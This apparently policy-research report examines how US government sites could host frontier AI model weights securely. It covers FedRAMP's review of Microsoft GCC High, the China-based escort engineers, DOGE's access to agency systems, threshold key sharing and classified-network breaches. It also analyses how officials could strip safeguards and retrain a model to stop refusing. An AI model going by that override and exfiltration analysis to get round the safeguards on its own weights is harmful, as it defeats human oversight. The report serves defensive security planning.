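Government buyers rarely run a test like that before they sign a contract. They decide mostly from documents the seller wrote and an assessment the seller paid for. Two recent American cases, both involving Microsoft, show how this can go wrong. They concern ordinary cloud services, but an agency would probably buy storage for model weights in much the same way.

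### The path to approval

A cloud company that wants federal customers first writes a security plan explaining how its service meets each requirement. Under FedRAMP (2026), this information goes into a "certification package", and the company remains responsible for its accuracy even if a consultant prepares it.

The company then hires an assessor. For every class except the entry-level Class A, the assessment must be no more than three months old when the company applies. FedRAMP tells assessors to check whether the company implemented the security measures it documented and whether they work. Assessors are supposed to inspect the running service, because a document can't prove that a measure exists. The company includes the assessor's summary in its own package, and the assessor has to check that the company hasn't changed its meaning.

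On the older route, known as Rev5, the next step is usually for an agency to sponsor the service by authorising it for its own use. FedRAMP then reviews the package, and other agencies can reuse that work. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted each service separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently.

Reuse only saves effort if agencies mostly accept the common standard. In May, FedRAMP (2026) published a draft of the current rules under which agencies were not to add their own security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. That is reasonable for an email service. But almost everything RAND recommends for weights at SL4, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data, would be an additional requirement, so an agency that wanted it would have to justify an exception.

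After approval, the company must keep FedRAMP and its customers informed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes quarterly reports that list incidents, changes and any vulnerabilities the company has decided to accept. The deadline for a first incident report used to be one hour in all cases. It now ranges from 15 minutes for serious incidents in a Class D service to one business day for trivial ones in Class A or B. The company must give 30 business days' notice of a change that brings substantial new risk, but it needs no permission for routine changes. The company itself decides which category each change belongs to.

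FedRAMP (2026) reports that messages about an emergency directive failed to reach cloud companies in 2025 because of badly kept inboxes. FedRAMP now sends test messages every quarter. In July 2026, 652 services answered, and FedRAMP began revoking the certifications of the ten that did not.

### GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026 ProPublica reported how FedRAMP came to approve it, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

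The Justice Department was the first to adopt Microsoft's GCC High. Microsoft paid for an outside assessment, the department did its own, and in early 2020 its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, authorised the product and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP received the package that April. By then, FedRAMP's public list of services already showed GCC High as "in process", which helped advertise it.

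FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between its servers and where it was encrypted. Anyone who intercepts data on an unencrypted part of the route can read it. Microsoft said diagramming every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted along the route. Members of the review team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

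After three years, FedRAMP's review of the Microsoft product had not gotten past Exchange Online. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review in October 2023, a few months after Chinese hackers read officials' email in Microsoft's cloud. His staff had spent 480 hours on the product and held 18 technical sessions with the company. Microsoft would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

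Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the assessor, and Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him. The department had a stake in the outcome, because it already relied on GCC High and would have found it costly to remove. (Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was no connection between the hiring and her decisions.)

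Meanwhile, other agencies and defence contractors had adopted the product. The Pentagon required contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. As the dispute dragged on, some contractors began to worry that they were breaching their contracts.

A new FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but noted in the same document that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, on condition of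 continued oversight, with a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. It said it never received the team's critical findings and has since met the conditions. Bergin said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said the programme had made significant reforms since 2020 and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves.

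ProPublica's account relies heavily on people from FedRAMP's side of the dispute, and poor documentation doesn't prove poor security. The account doesn't show that anyone has stolen data through a gap in GCC High's encryption. The Justice Department also thought the product was safer than its old data centres, and it may well be right. But the review failed at what GSA describes as FedRAMP's job, giving agencies enough information, because the reviewers concluded that they didn't have enough themselves.

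The case shows three weaknesses in the process. The first is that the company being assessed pays the assessor. FedRAMP knew this could be a problem and encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence what they would not put in a report. According to a former reviewer, two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP this way in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos said it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet and that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. GSA said that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, so the conflict is not unusual, but an assessor who criticises a client only in private gives little help to the agencies that read the report.

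Early use was probably the decisive problem. Suppose a product has a 5 percent chance of a breach that would cost $500 million, an expected loss of $25 million. A reviewer should reject it if doing so would cost agencies $5 million in delay. Once a dozen agencies depend on the product and removing it would cost $60 million, the same reviewer should probably approve it, although it is just as risky. A vendor therefore benefits if its product spreads during the review, and has little reason to hurry the review.

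FedRAMP is also very small. In March 2026 it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The July inbox test covered about 660 services, which works out to around 28 services per employee and $15,000 of budget per service. Reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High, or 12 weeks of one person's time, without getting through any of its services.

### Digital escorts

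The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, so it used staffing companies to hire "digital escorts", cleared Americans who pasted in commands for its engineers in China with little review. One escort told ProPublica that they had no real way of telling whether the work was malicious.

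Microsoft said it had disclosed this arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that Microsoft gave the department in February 2025. About two-thirds through the 125-page document, under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would accompany "non-screened personnel". It did not mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad, including in China, or that the escorts could be contractors.

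The department's IT agency, DISA, reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to its assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether a company documents its security controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had done so. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, had not heard of the practice before it was reported. He called it a case of not asking the vendor "the perfect question".

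Microsoft defended itself by citing the escorts' training, the engineers' lack of direct access and an internal process called "Lockbox", which checked whether requests were safe. These measures would have reduced the risk, but a vendor's internal checks do not replace telling the customer. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department systems in July 2025.

The following month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. According to ProPublica, he said the programme had been designed to comply with contracting rules but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. ProPublica also found that China-based engineers had helped maintain systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

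The citizenship rule was meant to keep foreign governments from influencing the department's systems. Microsoft complied with the rule's wording because an American typed every command, but the person who decided what to type could be in China.

In September 2025 the department changed its rules. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to, ProPublica reported. Companies must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country, and the commands used. These rules are much closer to the original purpose than checking the escort's passport. They still allow some foreign engineers, and the logs will only help if someone who understands the commands reads them.

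### FedRAMP 20x and the AI fast track

FedRAMP has been replacing its old process with a new one called 20x. The main argument for 20x is that the old process was too slow. In a review of its 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) said that final authorisation had been taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Companies had also built separate government versions of their products, which were more expensive and worse than the commercial ones. Delay also harms security, because an agency that waits two years for a new service keeps running the old one.

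Under 20x, companies show that they meet "key security indicators", such as restricting network traffic and logging changes. Where possible, software checks these continuously, so an agency doesn't have to rely on a description that may be a year old. GSA (2025) said this could cut approval from months to a few weeks. Higher classes have more automated checks, as the table shows. The intended uses of Classes B and C come from Bennet (2026), *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*.

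| Class | Intended use | FedRAMP independent assessment | Automated checks for each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Newcomers that plan to move up | Optional, but the company needs a recent certificate from another scheme | Optional |
| B | Light or small-scale use, nothing essential | Required | At least one, recommended |
| C | Services used across an agency or in important systems | Required | At least two |
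| D | Work where a failure could be catastrophic | Required | At least four |

In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritise AI chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service needed business features such as single sign-on, a guarantee to keep customers' data separate, a place on GSA's purchasing schedule, and the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. GSA dropped the requirement for an agency sponsor, according to its *AI in action* (2025). FedRAMP (2025) planned to assess the first three services itself.

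That last step removes the assessor's conflict of interest but creates another, because the office that checked the services was also under pressure to get them adopted quickly. None of the criteria covers protecting the model's weights. That omission makes sense when the developer hosts the service, because a theft would mainly hurt the developer, but it means fast-track approval is not evidence that the weights are safe.

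By November 2026, the search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full Class C certification under FedRAMP 20x, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). ChatGPT had a pilot certification at Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government had one at Class B. Nearly 100 products, including at least one from Anthropic, had started the process. No service had a full 20x certification at Class D.

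The main argument against the reform is that FedRAMP now checks too little. Former staff told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp. If FedRAMP only makes sure that agencies have enough information, somebody at each agency has to study it, and many agencies don't have the people. FedRAMP is also short of people. In its first 20x pilot, it finished reviewing 13 of the 26 complete packages it received, partly because of a government shutdown, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. In September 2025, it called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk.

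Automated checks also find only what someone programmed them to look for. They would probably have caught the slow repairs in GCC High, but they would not have revealed that the escorts were taking instructions from engineers in China unless someone had thought to ask where the engineers were.

On balance, 20x looks like an improvement on the old process, under which FedRAMP spent nearly five years on GCC High and then approved it without getting its questions answered. Waterman has also become stricter about repairs. He said in July that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). It will be easier to judge how strict FedRAMP is when a widely used product fails a check.

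Two parts of the reform still under development matter more for weights. Under FedRAMP's September 2026 proposal, *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, Class D would add checks on foreign ownership and influence and give more assurance than the old High level. But 20x has so far covered only services that run on someone else's approved cloud. Companies that run their own physical infrastructure, as some AI developers do, would have to wait for the 2027 rules or use the older route, which closes to new applicants in June 2027.

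The other part concerns services that an agency runs for other agencies. FedRAMP's *RFC-0032 Offerings By Government* would exempt these services from most FedRAMP rules. FedRAMP would check that the paperwork was complete and rely on the agency's own authorisation. In November FedRAMP (2026) announced the outcome of the proposal and a pilot for a new "Class G". The rationale for the exemption is that FISMA already covers federal systems, but inspectors general rated most large civilian agencies "not effective" under that law. If a department hosted a frontier model for the rest of the government, the agencies using it would rely mainly on that department's judgement of its own security.

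### Contractors' own networks

FedRAMP covers cloud services, but a contractor that runs a model for the military may use its own machines. For years the Department of Defense mostly took contractors' word that they followed SP 800-171. Its inspector general published five audits between 2018 and 2023, and a special report summarising them in late 2023 found that contracting officials had repeatedly failed to verify compliance. Common weaknesses included a lack of two-step login or strong passwords and slow repair of known vulnerabilities.

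The Defense Department began writing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into contracts in November 2025. At Level 1, companies assess themselves each year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Some companies may assess themselves at that level, while others need a certificate from an outside firm every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements designed to counter sophisticated attackers, and government assessors check compliance. The department scheduled outside certification at Level 2 to become a normal condition of the relevant new contracts from November 2026.

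Outside checks should expose companies that claim to comply but don't. But at Level 2 the contractor chooses and pays the assessor, as under FedRAMP. In January 2025 the inspector general found that the department had not made sure that assessment firms met all the conditions for doing this work. A contractor can also get a conditional certificate with a score of 88 out of 110 and then has 180 days to fix the remaining problems, although it can't postpone some of the most important requirements.

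A more basic limitation is that CMMC protects only government information. A developer's commercial weights don't qualify, so a contractor could keep them on a server outside the assessed part of its network. A model fine-tuned on controlled military documents would probably count as government information. Level 3 is the only CMMC level that RAND's scale mentions, and it is one of many items at SL3.

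### A contract for hosting weights

The buying process mostly protects the customer's data, but a developer that hands over its weights needs those protected too. For example, current rules require a cloud company to report an incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of "federal customer data". Read literally, the rules might not require the company to tell FedRAMP if a thief copied a developer's weights from a government cloud and touched nothing else. The developer would have to get a reporting duty written into its own contract.

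Developers are better placed than agencies to test a host thoroughly, because they can afford it and have a strong reason to do it. A developer that pays for a test of a cloud company should want to hear about every flaw, unlike the cloud company itself, which hopes for a good result when it pays an assessor. This works less well if the developer badly wants the government's business, because then the developer, the host and the agency would all prefer a quick approval to a test that finds problems.

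Using a host before it passes review is more dangerous for model weights than for most data. An agency can try out an email service with unimportant messages and move the sensitive ones later, but a trial with the real weights exposes them to theft from the first day. If the host later fails its review, deleting the files won't undo a theft. An agency could avoid this by running the trial with an open-weight model of similar size, which would test the same machines and procedures without putting anything secret at risk.

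The escort case shows the limits of contract clauses that only specify who may do a job. A contract might allow only cleared Americans to administer the servers that hold the weights, but an administrator could still paste in commands from a supplier's support engineer abroad. The administrator could also approve commands written by an AI agent, which may soon be more common. An administrator who approves hundreds of an agent's commands a day without understanding them is in the same position as the escorts. RAND's rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code has the same weakness if neither of them can tell what the code does.

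Few officials could judge such a contract. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 at a single organisation, roughly four times FedRAMP's whole staff. The developer and the cloud company would know far more about the system than its reviewers, as Microsoft did with GCC High, and could outlast them.

### Lock-in

An agency suffers from vendor lock-in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that it stays even if it is unhappy. Lock-in affects security as well as price. The supplier has less reason to fix problems quickly because it can't easily lose the agency's business, and the agency has to live with the supplier's mistakes.

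Dudley (2026), in a ProPublica story excerpted in *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile*, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model was finding bugs in Microsoft's code faster than the company could patch them. In April 2026, the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint. Finding bugs before attackers do is good for security, and other companies' software may be no better. But an agency that has built its work around SharePoint can do little except wait for patches and hope nobody else finds the same bugs in the meantime.

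Several things can make it hard for an agency to replace a hosted model. Staff write prompts and build agents that suit one model. Fine-tuning on the agency's files doesn't carry over to a different model, so the agency would have to train again. The host's login system and monitoring tools may not work elsewhere. The Defense Department decided to drop Anthropic in February 2026, but more than six months later it was still preparing to move its classified work, even though the order had come from the president. An agency that discovered a serious flaw in its host's system might need just as long to move, and the weights would stay on that system for most of that time unless the agency was willing to switch the model off.

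Open-weight models reduce an agency's dependence on a developer, because the agency can move the files to another host. They don't help if the agency's records, logins and staff training are all tied to one cloud.

Using several suppliers would make it easier for an agency to leave any one of them, but it can also make model weights easier to steal. If three hosts hold the same closed model, a thief needs to break into only one. If each host has an independent 5 percent chance of a theft, using three hosts instead of one raises the chance of losing the weights from 5 percent to about 14 percent. It would be safer to keep the weights with one host and have a different model ready on another, so that the agency could shut down the first without stopping work.

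## Can government officials override the safeguards on their own systems?

The people in charge of a site can remove the safeguards on its model weights, whereas a hacker has to get round them. A minister or agency head can order staff to switch the safeguards off, replace anyone who objects and refuse to let auditors see the result. Some of this may be legal. It is also hard to detect as an attack, because the logins are genuine and any alarm goes to people who already know what is happening.

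Officials might want to override safeguards for ordinary reasons, such as copying a model to another agency that needs it. They might also want a model that refuses fewer requests. The Defense Department spent months trying to get Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions. An agency with the weights on its own machines could train the model to stop refusing, even if its contract prohibited it.

RAND listed "organizationally approved access" as an attack vector and warned that weights are much harder to secure when a state's intelligence services act against organisations in their own country. A government site is an extreme case of this problem because the state already owns the machines.

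### The order for "full and prompt access"

The main recent example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). President Trump created it by executive order on 20 January 2025 and told agency heads to give its central office "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and IT systems, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Agencies also set up their own DOGE teams. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration said DOGE was targeting waste and alleged fraud and upgrading technology. DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, but GAO noted that other DOGE staff could carry on.

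The order covered the kind of system a civilian agency would use to run a model. It did not cover classified networks, so it would not have applied to the Venado supercomputer once Venado moved to one. The order also gave political appointees a strong argument against cautious staff. A letter from House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2025) cites a CNN report that the energy secretary let a 23-year-old DOGE representative into the department's IT systems over the objections of its general counsel.

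### What GAO could not find out

At the request of Democratic members of Congress, GAO spent 18 months examining which systems DOGE's teams could enter at six agencies and whether the agencies had made the teams follow security rules.

| Agency | What it told GAO about access | What it showed GAO about security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Various levels of access to eight systems | Six team members had a privacy briefing, but only four were shown to have finished security training |
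| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access; no details of the level | Five of six had signed the rules |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial information | One background check under way; another from 2017, with no confirmation that the person passed |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial information | Nothing |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing | Nothing |
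| Department of Veterans Affairs | Nothing | Nothing |

The first four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total for contracts, grants, staff records and finances. According to the summary of GAO's *DOGE*, the auditors could not determine whether team members could view personal information or change data. GAO reported no theft or misuse at the six agencies, but it concluded that Congress and the public had no assurance that the agencies had used the necessary controls.

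*Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies disputed GAO's right to investigate. One was NOAA, whose general counsel said GAO lacked the authority to conduct an audit for a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. The other was the SEC, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026). If these agencies are right, the majority party in Congress can block an audit of its own president's administration by not requesting one.

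The CFPB called the inquiry a "fishing expedition", according to Bureaucracy Times, and said it unduly burdened the bureau. The CFPB, the SEC and the Education Department also cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of this affected its legal right to the records, FedScoop reported. GAO said it had routinely obtained such information in other cybersecurity audits, including from these agencies, and had kept it confidential.

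The Department of Health and Human Services also declined to give GAO screenshots and a walk-through of its systems, according to emails described in a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation*. The department said it had already provided extensive information and would keep engaging with GAO. In December 2026, the CFPB again left GAO's questions about data unanswered, this time about its consumer complaint system, according to Bracken's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026).

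GAO also had trouble with earlier administrations. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that President Biden's Education Department "regularly delayed" handing over information. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that the office was still getting what it needed for most of its work. She had also told staff of "some outright denials", including for data that agencies used to provide.

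### What happened at the Treasury

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments, did cooperate with GAO. The resulting report, *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), covers two DOGE employees whom the auditors call A and B.

Employee B joined the Treasury on 21 January 2025, in a post whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. The next day the department granted B an interim Secret clearance, before completing a background investigation. B soon had permission to view, copy and print data in three payment systems. An administrator misread a much-amended request, and for about a day B's account could also change payment data in one of those systems. B did not yet have the login details, and GAO found no changes.

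On 30 January B emailed two DOGE employees at another agency a spreadsheet of foreign-aid payments to more than 350 people. The same email contained the file's password. The bureau's filter did not stop the message because the filter mainly checked for personal data leaving the government. Officials said agencies exchange too much payment information to check it all. They found the email only when they examined B's laptop after B resigned on 6 February. They considered the disclosure low risk because it contained no addresses or Social Security numbers.

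Some controls worked. When B plugged in a USB device, the laptop blocked access to it. Software also blocked unauthorised programs and recorded what B did.

Employee A had "over the shoulder" access, which meant asking bureau staff to open a system and show the data. Because A never had an account, the logs recorded only the accounts of the staff who operated the systems, and the bureau could not give GAO a full list of what A saw.

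GAO selected 14 controls and found that the bureau had fully implemented five: blocking unauthorised software, controlling removable media, encrypting laptop disks, collecting logs and reviewing them. The bureau had not fully implemented any of the five controls on who gets access, which included screening, training and signed rules. B had neither finished the training nor signed the rules, and security officials had assumed B had signed because B had a laptop. GAO attributed the failures to missing procedures and mistakes, not to an order to skip steps. Still, the controls enforced by software did better than those that relied on an employee to make a well-connected newcomer wait.

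The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations. In response to two of the others, it said that B worked for the Treasury, not the bureau. As of September, it had not implemented any of the six.

The same gaps would matter at a site that stores model weights. If an official told an administrator to copy the files, the log would show a routine action by the administrator but not the official's order. A filter that allows transfers to other agencies would let the copy go to a less secure government network, where a foreign state could steal it more easily.

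Cooperation can also clear people of suspicion. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no sign that DOGE staff had used the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. GAO did not examine the period before 16 April because the board's inspector general was already investigating it.

### What the courts decided

Judges blocked some of DOGE's access at first, but higher courts mostly let it resume. In April 2025 a federal judge limited DOGE to anonymised Social Security data and required that trained and vetted staff handle it, according to MeriTalk. An appeals court left that order in place later that month. Judge Robert King wrote that only a few of the agency's most trusted employees had access as broad as DOGE's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025).

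The Supreme Court suspended the order in June 2025, and the full appeals court threw it out on 10 April 2026. The appeals court ruled that, on the evidence available when the judge issued the order, the unions and retirees who sued had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). By then the government had conceded in a court filing that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed sensitive Social Security data, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026).

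Sandiford (2025) reported in *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies* that in August 2025 the same appeals court had lifted a block on DOGE's access to sensitive data at the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management. Earlier in that case, one of the court's judges wrote that "abstract access to personal information" was not enough to show a concrete injury. These rulings concerned temporary orders and did not finally settle whether the access was legal.

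A developer might find it easier to show irreparable harm, since nobody can recall a copied model. But the courts would probably act too late to prevent the copying. A judge barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems on 8 February 2025, nine days after B sent the spreadsheet. Copying a 2-terabyte model over an office connection takes less than five hours.

### Which controls survive an order

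A control can withstand an order from the top only if somebody outside the chain of command has to cooperate in removing it.

| Control | Can the site's leaders remove it alone? | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training, signed rules and contract terms | Yes | Waive or ignore them |
| Permissions and filters | Yes | Have an administrator change the settings |
| Approval by two people in the same agency | Yes | Replace whoever refuses |
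| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Yes, but it takes physical work | Swap the hardware or carry out the drives |
| Decryption key held by another body | No | Put pressure on that body, or attack the hardware |
| Logs copied to another body | Not the entries already sent | Cut the connection, which the other body would notice |

RAND's rule that two people must approve sensitive changes works well against a single corrupt employee, but much less well against a boss who can replace anyone who refuses. If half of a site's administrators would refuse an improper order, that boss has an 87.5 percent chance of finding a willing one within three attempts, and needing two only makes the search longer.

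An outside key holder is harder for officials to bypass. The weights arrive encrypted, and each time the server starts, its processor sends the key holder a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The key holder releases the key only if the fingerprint matches an approved version. Confidential computing then keeps the decrypted weights hidden from the site's administrators. If an official orders a software change that would allow the weights to be exported, the fingerprint changes and the key holder can refuse to release the key. This arrangement does not stop a copy that is already running, unless the key expires and the server has to request it again. It may also fail against a government that has the machine and can take the processor apart.

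Several bodies can share a key so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose the key is 7. Somebody draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three bodies one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the y-axis at 7. One body alone can't work out the key, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

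Deciding who should hold the shares is harder. A key holder needs to be independent of the president, as GAO is. When DOGE tried to assign a team to GAO in May 2025, GAO refused because it belongs to Congress and is not subject to presidential orders, according to Connecticut Public's *DOGE tried assigning a team to the Government Accountability Office. It refused* (2025). But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that GAO's head may not exercise executive power, which might include deciding when a department can run a model. Inspectors general would be a weaker choice because the president can dismiss those of the large departments.

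The developer could hold a share, but it could then stop a government system by refusing to cooperate. US officials used a similar fear to justify labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That dispute also shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that says no.

Outside logs would have made GAO's audit much easier, although they don't prevent anything. If every entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, nobody can delete or rewrite part of the record without being detected. An auditor who receives the entries as they are made doesn't have to ask the agency for them 18 months later. The system would also have to record who gave each instruction, or it would miss somebody like employee A.

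### The case for letting officials in

Elected governments have a strong claim to control the systems they pay for. If a new administration could not access its own computers, permanent staff or suppliers would hold power that voters never gave them. Those staff may also be hiding waste or their own mistakes. At the Treasury, the bureau followed its procedure for approving B's access, and the department had approved B's projects, but there were failures in the safeguards around that access.

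Company executives can override safeguards too. A chief executive can tell an engineer to copy the weights, and can fire one who refuses. Outsiders would be less likely to find out, since few AI companies face audits like GAO's, which made even the agencies' refusals public. But a government can investigate a company and take it to court, and it is much harder to force a government to investigate itself.

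Officials have a stronger claim to some kinds of control over a system than to others. A government needs to use a model, decide what work it does and shut it down in an emergency, but it seldom needs an unencrypted copy of the weights. A site could therefore let its leaders switch the model off on their own authority but require an outside key holder's agreement before anyone exports the weights or changes the software that protects them.

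## How well have classified systems kept their secrets?

Classified systems have stricter safeguards than the civilian networks involved in most public breaches and audits, and they seem to hold up well against outsiders. Cleared staff have done far more damage than outsiders have. Insiders stole some of the American government's hacking tools. These tools are the nearest precedent for model weights because they are also files that anyone with a copy can use.

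### What national-security hosting adds

Six safeguards set classified hosting apart from ordinary hosting.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attacks it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted staff | Investigators check a person's history, finances and foreign contacts before anyone grants a clearance | Bribery, extortion, planted employees |
| Accredited rooms | Locks, guards and shielding; nobody may bring in a phone | Physical break-ins, eavesdropping, leaked signals |
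| Separate networks | The machines have no ordinary route to the internet | Remote use of stolen passwords, forged logins and software flaws |
| Checked transfer points | Staff or filtering equipment inspect files that cross between networks | Malware on drives, tampered updates, copies on their way out |
| Need-to-know compartments | People may see only the secrets their job requires | Wide misuse of one account, by its owner or by a thief |
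| Counter-intelligence | Specialists look for foreign spies and for staff who behave suspiciously | Recruited insiders, compromised suppliers |

These safeguards at least partly cover most of RAND's nine categories of attack. They protect least against attacks on AI software. RAND noted that attackers once slipped a malicious package into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. Anyone who copied that version onto a classified network would have brought the package with it, unless the check at the transfer point caught it.

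Shielding a room against stray signals helps protect decryption keys, which are small enough to leak this way. Researchers have extracted keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. Many experts think such signals are far too weak a channel to leak a whole model stored in a 2-terabyte file.

Separating a network from the internet does not always isolate it completely. Many Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended connections happened about 300 times a year, though it is unclear whether that figure covers one network or many. RAND also cited a count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. Researchers suspected that states were behind all of them.

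Vetting has limits too, because people change after they get a clearance and some lie from the start. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for well over a decade while working in American intelligence. A recruiter can also pose as someone the employee would want to help, such as a campaigner for openness, so a person who would never knowingly work for a foreign state may do so unknowingly.

### The 2008 infection

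The best-documented outside infection of American classified networks began with a flash drive in the Middle East, as Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn confirmed two years later (Pellerin, 2010, *Lynn*). Someone had used the drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one, according to a report on the website of CHDS, a US homeland security school. Lynn said that before the infection, the Defense Department had not believed anyone could get into its classified networks.

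The drive carried a worm called agent.btz, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove it. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service. Some of the people who cleaned up the worm doubted this, because it was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had rated very low risk. It's also unclear whether any data left the networks. The worm could open a back door and send files to a remote server, but the Secret and Top Secret networks had only very limited connections to the internet. The intruders may never have learned that their worm had got in.

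The military banned thumb drives only after the infection, so the main problem seems to have been a missing rule. Administrators could also have helped prevent the infection by simply switching off the Windows feature that automatically started programs on a newly inserted drive.

A site that hosts a model has to bring new weights and software across the same kind of gap. If malware gets in with them, isolation still makes theft hard, but it protects less against tampering, which doesn't require sending anything back out.

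### Cleared insiders

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA computers in Hawaii, copied a very large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists. As an administrator he had access to far more than he needed to read for his job, and nothing stopped him from carrying the files out. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded by announcing a two-person rule for administrators, similar to the one RAND later recommended at SL3.

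The CIA was slow to learn from earlier breaches at other agencies. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the agency's largest data loss and concluded that an employee had stolen the files in spring 2016. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the leak.

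The network that held the tools had passed accreditation and met all the agency's requirements at the time. Yet its users shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. Old data stayed available indefinitely, there were no effective controls on removable media, and nobody monitored what users did.

The CIA's ordinary office network had better safeguards than the hacking unit's network. The latter was a "mission system", the CIA's term for a system that a unit runs itself, outside the control of the central IT staff, to work faster. The CIA task force found that no single officer had the power to ensure every system was secure, so nobody was accountable.

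A government AI site could easily develop the same problem. Its work would be specialised and urgent, and the people who built the site would understand it better than the central IT department would. Its managers would be under pressure to get models running, as the hacking unit was under pressure to build tools. Accreditation would be a weak safeguard if it didn't require monitoring of the weight files.

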